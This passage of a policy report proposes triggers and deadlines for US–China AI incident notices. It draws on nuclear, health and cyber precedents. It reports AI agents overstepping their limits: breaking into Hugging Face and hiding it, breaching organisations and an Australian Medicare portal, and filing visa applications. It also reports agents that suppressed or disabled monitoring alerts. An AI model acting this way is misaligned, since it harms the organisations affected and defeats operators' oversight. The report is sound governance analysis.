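| Unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knew the cause, and doctors suspected a new disease | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | No proof of spread between people, but many patients had no link to the market where most had been exposed | Unclear |
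| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers | Probably |

Two clear answers were enough to require a notice, but WHO first heard of the outbreak from other sources. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO's epidemic information service picked up a report from ProMED, a US-based disease-alert network, according to an AFP report in Dawn. WHO asked China for information on 1 and 2 January and received it on 3 January.

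Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told BBC News (2021) that the outbreak was reportable and that China's failure to report it clearly violated the regulations. WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, was less critical of China's timing. The South China Morning Post reported him saying that governments have 24 to 48 hours to verify an event and that Chinese officials had contacted WHO immediately once it asked.

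The regulations allow both views because they don't specify exactly when the time limits start. The two limits add up to 72 hours. Counting from 27 December, when a Wuhan hospital reported several unexplained cases to a district disease control centre, the deadline was 30 December. Counting from 30 December, when Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, it was 2 January. Counting from 31 December, when Beijing sent experts to the city, it was 3 January, the day Chinese officials briefed WHO. Gostin still has the better argument, because China gave that briefing in answer to WHO's questions and the regulations require a government to report without being asked.

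The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that doctors in Wuhan had spotted the cluster quickly. The summary of its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), called the formal procedures for notifying WHO and declaring an emergency "much too slow" and some of the duties to share information "too vague". According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the panel thought that WHO's rules held back rapid action and that nobody had applied the precautionary principle to the early evidence. The panel wanted the rules to distinguish between kinds of pathogen, because a virus that spreads through the air leaves much less time to act than one that doesn't.

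The late notice itself accounts for only a few days of delay. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January, and Chinese officials confirmed on television on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January. When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and most governments still did too little. A prompt notice might have brought the later steps forward, but only if it came with better information about the patients, which the panel said was also slow to arrive.

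Governments had reason to hesitate before reporting an outbreak, because other countries might respond with travel restrictions. By 23 March 2020, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed travel restrictions related to COVID-19, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. The regulations discourage unwarranted restrictions because they can harm the economies of countries that report, but this did little to protect South Africa in November 2021. After its scientists quickly reported a new variant, later named Omicron, other governments banned flights from the region within days. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out that prompt reporting depends on willingness as well as on the capacity to detect an outbreak, and South Africa's experience is unlikely to have made governments more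 willing to report.

Under the regulations, WHO generally keeps a government's report from other states until it declares an emergency or another listed condition applies. A government can therefore ask for advice about a worrying cluster of cases without immediately setting off border closures.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's members amended the regulations on 1 June 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks the changes against the old text, shows that members kept the four questions and the 24-hour limit. The flow chart now expressly includes clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, a description that closely matches the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019.

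Two permissions also became recommendations, with "should" replacing "may". A government that has too little information to answer the four questions should now keep WHO informed. If a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess a serious event, WHO should tell other states what it knows. "Should" is still weaker than "shall", and a new committee to oversee the regulations cannot punish anyone.

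The amendments also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's director-general can declare one when a disease has spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and disrupted societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

Governments didn't settle when the 48 hours begin. In the proposals collected by WHO (2023), Russia and Malaysia wanted to count from the moment a country's focal point receives information about the event, and India, the United States and New Zealand proposed nearly the same thing. The adopted article includes neither proposal.

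The 2024 amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. WHO (2024) gave a later date, 19 September 2026, for countries not bound by an earlier set of amendments from 2022. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it.

### Cyber incidents

The cyber arrangements are much looser. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted their first measures on cyber risks in December 2013 and added five more in March 2016. OSCE's *Decision No. 1202* (2016) contains the combined list. Members volunteer their views on threats, and each decides how much to disclose. They also exchange information and hold consultations to reduce the risk that one state misreads another's activity. National experts meet at least three times a year, but no event obliges a member to send a notice.

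The Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) said the text reflected elements of its own approach, including that the measures are voluntary. Governments therefore have no reporting duty to comply with.

The United Nations has concentrated on helping governments know whom to contact in other countries. Expert groups recommended a directory of national contacts in 2013 and 2015, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The directory opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). It lists both diplomats and technical staff. By February 2025, 116 countries had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). About 77 UN members still had no contact listed.

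UN staff check the directory with "ping" tests, sending each contact a test message to see who answers. UNIDIR (2023), which studied similar networks before the directory opened, explains that such tests measure how long contacts take to respond, and warns that contact details can go out of date. An official who answers a test quickly may still have orders to say nothing about a real incident.

The United States and Russia set up a cyber arrangement in June 2013. It linked their computer emergency teams, let both governments send messages about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, and added a direct line between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

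The United States first used the link between the centres for this purpose on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election, to complain about hackers targeting state election systems. Washington wrote, according to NBC Philadelphia, that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, only three of which were substantive. Moscow denied any connection with the hacking and said it had suffered some of the same activity.

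American officials gave different accounts of the choice of channel. One said that using it "was part of the messaging", according to Lawfare. But Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told the committee that she didn't regard using it as an escalation and that it answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington was bypassing the standard channels.

According to CyberScoop, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said afterwards that the activity seemed to have decreased. This is weak evidence that the message worked, because President Obama had already warned Putin in person in September and the United States had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October.

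The Americans were the victims, and they decided for themselves that the hacking warranted a message. To make their complaint useful, they had to send technical details, which showed Moscow some of what they had detected. An honest Russian reply would have meant admitting to an operation against an election. Like the US–China cyber hotline of 2015, the arrangement did not require a government to report its own problems unprompted.

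### Applying these rules to AI

Nuclear and health officials have to report some events before anyone abroad has been harmed. A similar rule for AI would cover an escaped agent that could reach foreign networks, even if it had done no damage. Elmgren and Koh's trigger would leave that case out. The rule would be harder to apply to AI because nobody can forecast where an agent with stolen passwords will go, whereas meteorologists can forecast a radioactive cloud's path from the wind and the size of the release. Officials would probably do better with a few questions, as in Annex 2, than with a numerical threshold.

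The nuclear convention's phrase "assumed or established cause" would be worth copying. In the hospital example, country A could write at nine o'clock that it assumes the agent left a test environment by accident, has established that the company shut down one copy, and doesn't yet know about others. If the assumption proves wrong, A can correct it without seeming to have lied.

The American and Russian proposals of 2023 suggest that rivals can agree to start the time limit for reporting when the national contact office receives the information. But that limit would not cover any time the company spends deciding whether to tell the office. In Wuhan, three days passed between the hospital's report to the district and the city's urgent notices.

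Governments will have less reason to stay silent if they expect the news to come out anyway. WHO could question China within a day because a public website and a disease-alert network had already mentioned the pneumonia cases. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of WHO for AI, but they could agree that either may ask about a suspected incident based on any source, including a security company, a victim or a news report. The other would have to acknowledge the question within hours. The answer may be a denial, as it was in the 2016 exchange. Outside sources also help only when an event leaves traces abroad, as Chernobyl did. An AI agent caught inside its own company's network might leave none.

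## Which AI events should set off an urgent notice?

The US government has given two descriptions of the events it wants the incident channel to cover. On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security but didn't elaborate, The Straits Times reported. On 10 November he spoke of prompt notice of serious incidents involving each side's own models. The word "serious" is his, since the Azerbaijani news agency Report quotes the official text of his speech. Neither description is specific enough for a duty officer to decide whether to send a message. Outside experts have been more specific, but they disagree, mainly about whether someone must have been harmed before a notice is sent.

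### Four possible scopes

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. This would produce few notices, each easy for officials to justify to their superiors. Lawmakers have mostly used harm as the threshold too. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. If the hospital network in country B restored its records from backups after two days, lawyers could argue for months over whether the disruption had been irreversible.

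Numerical thresholds would remove some of the vagueness, but there is no agreement on where to set them. An undated policy brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would require a notice when an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). That dollar figure is 5,000 times the brief's. Under the lower figure, an AI agent that botched a software update at a single mid-sized company could trigger a diplomatic notice, while the hospital case might not meet the higher one.

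Under a European finance rule that falls in between, banks and other financial firms judge a computer failure on several measures, such as whether it affected more than 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours or reached two or more EU countries. Negotiators could borrow this approach, though they would need different measures for a hospital or a power grid.

A more serious problem with a harm threshold is that the notice comes too late. Once an American AI system has done serious damage in China, Chinese officials already know about the damage. A notice can still help them explain it, as the hospital example shows, but can't help them prevent it. The company may also not know that the threshold has been crossed. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer can often see a dangerous event, such as the theft of a model, without seeing the harm that follows elsewhere, while the people who see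 the harm don't know about the event that led to it.

Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a notice would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This trigger doesn't depend on harm, so a company can often tell from its own logs whether it has been met. Such a break-in also happens early, and it is the kind of AI accident a foreign government could most easily mistake for an attack.

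But Triolo's trigger leaves out dangers that don't involve a break-in, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It also includes many incidents that Beijing doesn't need to know about. "In either country" would cover an American agent that strayed into an American company's website, and Washington is unlikely to want to report every such case to China.

"Unauthorised" is also harder to apply than it looks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a practice copy of an American government form failed to load. An Anthropic model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August 2026, filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. The model arguably had permission to open the page, as any applicant does, but it had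 no permission to submit anything.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, technicians in both countries can work together on the clean-up, but after an attack each government will want its own security services to look at the evidence first. If notices of accidents and notices of attacks used different forms, the recipient would be less likely to mistake an offer of help for an accusation.

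Under this division, somebody has to know the cause before choosing the form, but neither country knew it at first in the hospital example. The American and Soviet drafters of 1971 avoided this problem by including "unexplained" incidents. Sisson also limits accidents to research, so her division has no obvious place for a finished product that goes wrong at a customer's office.

If urgent notices cover deliberate attacks, a government may also have to warn the state it suspects of the attack. Gomez and colleagues applied their escalation test to a cyber-espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. They found that the campaign required immediate international escalation. On a US–China channel, Washington would have to warn Beijing about an operation it blamed on Beijing. Elmgren and Koh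 would avoid this by excluding hostile acts by states. Notices could still cover misuse by criminals or terrorists, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders.

The widest scope would also cover advances in what AI can do. A government would send a notice when a company's model crossed a danger threshold, or when AI systems took over AI research so fast that progress might suddenly speed up, even if nothing had gone wrong. The argument for this is that surprise is itself dangerous. If a rival hears from rumours or spies that an American laboratory has built something extraordinary, it may assume the worst about how the US government intends to use it. With a few weeks' warning, the rival could also strengthen its networks.

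However, a government that receives a capability notice can do little about it immediately. The automation of research also happens over months, so no particular day would call for a notice. The American government may not even have the information to send. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Future Society, a policy organisation, adds that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Washington would therefore be asking Beijing to respond to news that Washington itself had no plan for handling. Such notices could also reveal commercial and military secrets.

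News about AI capabilities fits better into scheduled exchanges than into urgent notices. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, makes a similar distinction. In a presentation published by NIST, the American standards agency, it places "capabilities of concern" under information sharing and keeps incident reporting separate. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to estimate when it might develop a model beyond its highest risk tier, so that the authorities can prepare. Two governments could exchange such estimates at each meeting, which would be more useful than an alarm months later.

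### The scopes applied to 2026

Agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An OpenAI agent also got into the Medicare portal, an Australian government site for health data.

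In the fourth case, OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on its own scale, though nothing had gone wrong. The table shows whether each scope would have required the US to notify China of these events, with the stray visa applications as a milder test.

| Event | Serious harm only | Unauthorised access by an agent in either country | Research accident or deliberate attack | Widest scope |
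|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Doubtful | Yes, because the platform is based in the United States | Yes, as an accident | Yes |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Doubtful | Only if an affected organisation was in the United States or China | Yes, as an accident | Yes |
| Medicare portal access | Doubtful | No, because Australia is neither country | Probably, as an accident | Yes |
| Astra rated Critical | No | No | No | Yes |
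| Visa applications | No | Arguable | Yes, as an accident | Yes |

Limiting urgent notices to events that cause serious harm seems too narrow. Under that rule, the Chinese government might have received no official notice in a year when AI agents broke into several organisations and a foreign government's website. Chinese officials would reasonably have wanted to know whether their own systems might be attacked next.

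The widest scope fails for a different reason. The Astra notice would have given other governments almost no new information, because OpenAI had said publicly on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level and then announced the rating on 1 September. A capability notice would be more useful if a company kept its discovery secret, but then its own government might not know about it either.

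Under Triolo's wording, Washington would not have to notify Beijing about the Medicare portal because the system was Australian, even though this is the only case in the table in which an American company's agent is known to have entered a foreign government's system. Washington would have to notify Beijing about Hugging Face, a platform in its own country. Beijing would have had some interest in that news because Chinese developers publish models on the platform, but the location of the servers is a poor guide to how much the other side needs a warning.

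The timeline of the Hugging Face break-in supports some kind of early trigger. For four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the company whose agents were responsible had not identified them. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have faced a coordinated break-in by hundreds of agents running on American models, with no explanation from anyone in the United States.

### A worked illustration of the threshold

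Most events will be ambiguous when a duty officer first hears of them. She therefore needs a way to decide how much doubt is acceptable, which she can get by comparing the likely benefit of a notice with its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the event is serious, *H* the harm that a warning would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of sending a notice that turns out to be needless. She should notify when

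*p* × *H* > *C*.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent has left its test environment, and the engineers estimate a 2% chance that this is serious. If it is, a warning would avert harm *H*, which is 100 times the burden *C* of a needless notice. The expected benefit of notifying, *p* × *H*, is then 0.02 × 100 *C*, or 2 *C*, so the officer should notify even though the event is very probably not serious. With these stakes, a notice is worth sending at any probability above about 1%.

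*H* is the harm a *warning* would avert, which may be much less than the total harm. It is close to zero if the other side already knows, as with Astra, or can do nothing with the information. In the hospital example, *H* is large because B's cabinet has not yet decided how to respond. *H* also falls with each hour of delay, since a list of stolen passwords, for example, is much more useful before the agent has used them than after.

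A needless notice takes up working hours at both duty offices, causes the company some embarrassment, and gives away any secrets it contains. The harm from a single notice is small, but it grows when there are many. Under this rule, 49 of every 50 notices about 2% events will be needless, and after a year of them recipients may stop reading carefully. This may be what happened to Norway's letter about its 1995 rocket launch.

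The officer can account for this by multiplying *H* by the share of notices that the recipient acts on. If B acts on half of them, the expected benefit in the example falls from 2*C* to *C*, and she gains nothing by notifying. If B acts on fewer than half, she should not notify B of a 2% event.

Suppose country A has 100 such events in a year, each with a 2% chance of being serious, and ten more worrying ones, each with a 20% chance. It could report all 110 or only the ten. Suppose also that B acts on 90% of notices when it gets ten a year but on only 30% when it gets 110. Measuring everything in units of *C* gives these averages:

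| | Report all 110 | Report only the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events reported | 4 | 2 |
| Needless notices | 106 | 8 |
| Share of notices B acts on | 30% | 90% |
| Harm averted | 120 | 180 |
| Cost of needless notices | 106 | 8 |
| Net benefit | 14 | 172 |

Country A does much better by reporting less, even though it misses half of the serious events. Each of the 100 minor notices would have been worth sending if it had been the only one. Reporting everything is better only if Country B still acts on roughly 70% of the notices.

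This favors sorting events into tiers. A can send the 100 minor events in a routine summary that doesn't need immediate attention, so B can focus on the ten serious ones. Most of the daily notices under New START were similarly routine.

The formula can help negotiators choose a few plain questions for duty officers to answer, like the four that health officials use for outbreaks. Duty officers can't apply the formula itself, because no official will know whether a probability is 0.5%, 2% or 10%.

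### What emergency planners have worked out

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate one. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. This favours sending a notice while the facts are still uncertain.

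Gomez and colleagues have built the most detailed test so far. Assessors work through eight criteria to decide whether to escalate an incident internationally, send an alert, or discard it. The researchers applied the test to ten incidents, escalating five, sending alerts for two, and discarding three. Ten is a small sample, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

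Under their test, three kinds of event go straight to escalation, even if no one has been harmed: an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), or a developer loses control of its system. The researchers consider early escalation justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The 2% illustration suggests that "likely" is too strict for a simple notice. Telling another country to watch its logs demands far less of it than asking it to help contain something, so a lower probability should be enough for a notice.

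The test can also count small incidents together if they share a cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision. Counting incidents together matters for AI because companies run many copies of a model and repeat the same evaluations, so one badly configured evaluation can produce several break-ins.

Some harms, however, occur all the time. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this were enough to trigger an urgent notice, governments would send one every week, and the notices would soon stop signalling urgency. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate of harm changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Escapes from test environments may need the same treatment if they become common. The two governments could compare the usual rate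 at their regular meetings and send a notice only when it rises suddenly.

Other parts of the test would work badly between Washington and Beijing. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, and the researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A government that waited for such confirmation could miss the hours when a notice is most useful. The researchers also discarded a case of military targeting, because existing AI rules generally exclude military systems. A US–China channel with the same exclusion would leave out some of the accidents most likely to start a war.

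*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) covers where an AI system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. These are useful questions for a duty officer who can't yet judge how serious an escape is. An agent that has escaped one program on an isolated machine is much less worrying than one with an internet connection and somebody's password, even if both escaped through the same mistake.

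### A short list with deadlines

The best single trigger may be an action by an autonomous system that the other country could mistake for an attack, which Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* raises as a possibility. This trigger directly serves the channel's purpose, and it applies regardless of where the servers are, how much damage there is or what type of model was involved. By itself, though, it would not cover an escape that nobody abroad has noticed yet. The list below adds loss of control and a few other events. Each deadline runs from when the sender's national contact office learns of the event.

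| Tier | What sets it off | First message |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | An AI system is acting outside its operators' authority, can reach outside networks, and they have not confirmed that every copy has stopped | Within one hour |
| Immediate | An AI system has done something that the other country could mistake for an attack, including any interference with its military or nuclear systems | Within one hour |
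| Same day | An AI agent has broken into systems in the other country, but its operators have stopped every copy | Within 24 hours |
| Same day | Three or more break-ins in any country within six months have the same cause | Within 24 hours |
| Same day | A third party has stolen a frontier model's weights, or a model has given someone serious help with a weapon of mass destruction | Within 24 hours |
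| Scheduled | Other escapes and near misses, crossed capability thresholds, and faster automation of AI research | In a monthly summary or at the next meeting |

Loss of control belongs at the top of the list partly because people in both countries already want to talk about it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged officials to discuss the risk before the September talks. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the Hugging Face case as a reason to keep communicating.

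Stolen weights are in the second tier because a few hours' extra warning would rarely help the recipient much. The trigger covers only theft by third parties, because a government that suspected the other would make the accusation through some other channel. On 8 September, American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of copying from American models, The Straits Times reported. They called this a malicious campaign and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

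On this list, the Hugging Face break-in would have required an immediate notice on 20 July, or as soon as OpenAI told the government, because OpenAI was still containing its agents. Anthropic's three breaches would have required a same-day notice even if none of the organisations was Chinese, because all three resulted from misconfigured tests and another could have reached a Chinese organisation. The visa applications and Astra's rating would have gone into the monthly summary, as would the Medicare access if OpenAI had already stopped the agent. Beijing would have received two urgent notices about these five events, few enough for someone to read each one properly.

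This test is generous because it includes only events that became public. Nobody outside the companies knows how many escapes they catch and never announce. If hundreds of these escapes met the first trigger each year, the one-hour notices would become routine and the two governments would have to narrow the trigger, perhaps by requiring evidence that the agent had used an outside network.

In the hospital example, country A's company shut down the agent at 04:10, but its engineers didn't know whether other copies were running. Both immediate triggers apply. Even if the engineers had been wrongly certain they'd stopped every copy, the second trigger would still have required a message, because unreadable patient records look like an attack. The triggers overlap deliberately because a company's first account of an accident is often wrong.

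The undated brief that proposes the $200,000 threshold gives governments a deadline of 48 hours after the incident. In the Hugging Face incident, that deadline would have passed on 15 July, five days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Counting from when the contact office learns of the incident avoids this problem, but the company may take much longer than an hour to tell the office.

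*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify their government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. Under the 24-hour rule, the company in the hospital example could have waited until 04:10 the next morning, 16 hours after B's cabinet met. If it had, A's duty officer would have had nothing to send before the meeting.

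## How would a government learn of an AI event in time to pass it on?

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the company took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell the Australians. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. A one-hour deadline for notices between governments would not have shortened any of these delays, because the hour starts only when a government's contact office learns of the event.

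### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. The model had trouble finding the figure and tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands without an account or password on the server of a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia.

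On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of this sequence from them, in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
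| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Technicians confirm the flaw, and the agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | 92 |
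| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the time from the break-in to the email as 84 days, but it counts from an American date, 18 June, to an Australian one. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days.

Detecting the break-in took longest. OpenAI found it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted the company to go back through billions of old training and test runs. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the break-in much later or not at all.

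OpenAI then waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, Bot Mutiny reports. But its first message was still inaccurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and on 18 September Australian officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. Ten days later, OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early message with a later correction would have served the Australians better. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

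The way the news arrived partly explains the Australian government's own nine-day delay. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox about a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled the email as a report of a software flaw. Its staff checked that the flaw was real and rated the impact as low. Nobody brought in the AI Safety Institute until an official in the minister's office suggested it on 19 September, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

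Agents had also accessed three other Australian agencies' websites. OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the national health institute on 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The institute heard from OpenAI the day Albanese made the affair public.

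OpenAI wrote directly to the Australians. An American company would probably be less willing to do the same with a Chinese ministry, and US officials would want to see the message first. A notice to China would then have to pass through two governments, each of which could lose several days as the Australians did.

### Why Hugging Face took days

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents just a week after the attack ended, and disclosed this publicly the next day. It was much faster because Hugging Face had already done the first part of the work. OpenAI knew from Hugging Face's announcement what to look for in its own records.

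OpenAI also published before it had finished investigating. In its July statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI described the findings as preliminary and said sharing them would help defenders. The same reasoning applied to the Medicare portal a month later. One likely difference is that the Hugging Face attack was already public, whereas the Australians had noticed nothing.

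Victims can therefore be the fastest source of news, but only when they are good at spotting intruders, as a technology company like Hugging Face may be. In the hospital example, country B's cybersecurity agency takes four hours to trace the intrusion to a company in country A, which looks optimistic compared with the Medicare case.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review, which could have reduced the 54 days to minutes. But there is reason for caution, because OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California has since sued the company and cites that report in its complaint, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

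### What companies have to report

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) lists three AI safety laws passed by American states: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law that requires outside safety audits. The table compares the reporting duties in the California and New York laws with those in Europe and China.

| Rules | What companies report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
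|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
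| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the act; under the code, 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025 | Cyber incidents above set levels of damage | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

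How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadlines. SB 53 is narrower than Jacobs (2025) suggests in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, which describes it as covering autonomous cyberattacks and models that behave deceptively. Under the statute, theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A cyberattack counts if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale. Deception counts when a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

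The Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California. If the law had covered it, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australians. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, and the European code's five days for a serious cyber breach on 17 August. But these deadlines all run from the company's discovery or judgement, so none would have shortened the first 54 days. They are also long for an emergency. In the hospital example, a company that used all of New York's 72 hours would report three days after the break-in, long after B's cabinet had made its decision.

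The European duty is also limited to models that companies put on the EU market, and it is doubtful whether these include an experimental model that only its developer uses. The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the act, so its exact deadlines do not bind a developer that has not signed it.

On paper, China's rules are by far the fastest. A provincial cyberspace office has one hour to pass the most serious reports to the national regulator, which could hear of an incident five hours after the company does. No office in Washington can count on hearing that quickly. But the Chinese drafters seem to have written the rules for victims of incidents, because they define an incident by the damage to networks and data and the effect on the state, society or economy. A Chinese company whose agent had damaged a hospital in Ohio could argue that the rules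 did not apply. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not fill this gap. They require providers to report illegal content, and they exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China.

Australia wants to require companies to report incidents like the one it experienced. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies would also have to report AI systems that don't behave as intended, even without a cyber incident. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad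 umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which relays a Reuters report.

### Who in Washington would hear?

Lee and Hedlin found that federal law imposes no equivalent duty. Federal cyber rules mostly apply to the victims of incidents. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and a 2022 law directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement was written for a developer whose AI agent has broken into someone else's network.

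The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September does little to change this. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Better controls could help a company notice an escape sooner, but they would not ensure that the company told the government.

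The White House's Super Intelligence Force called for immediate disclosure, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

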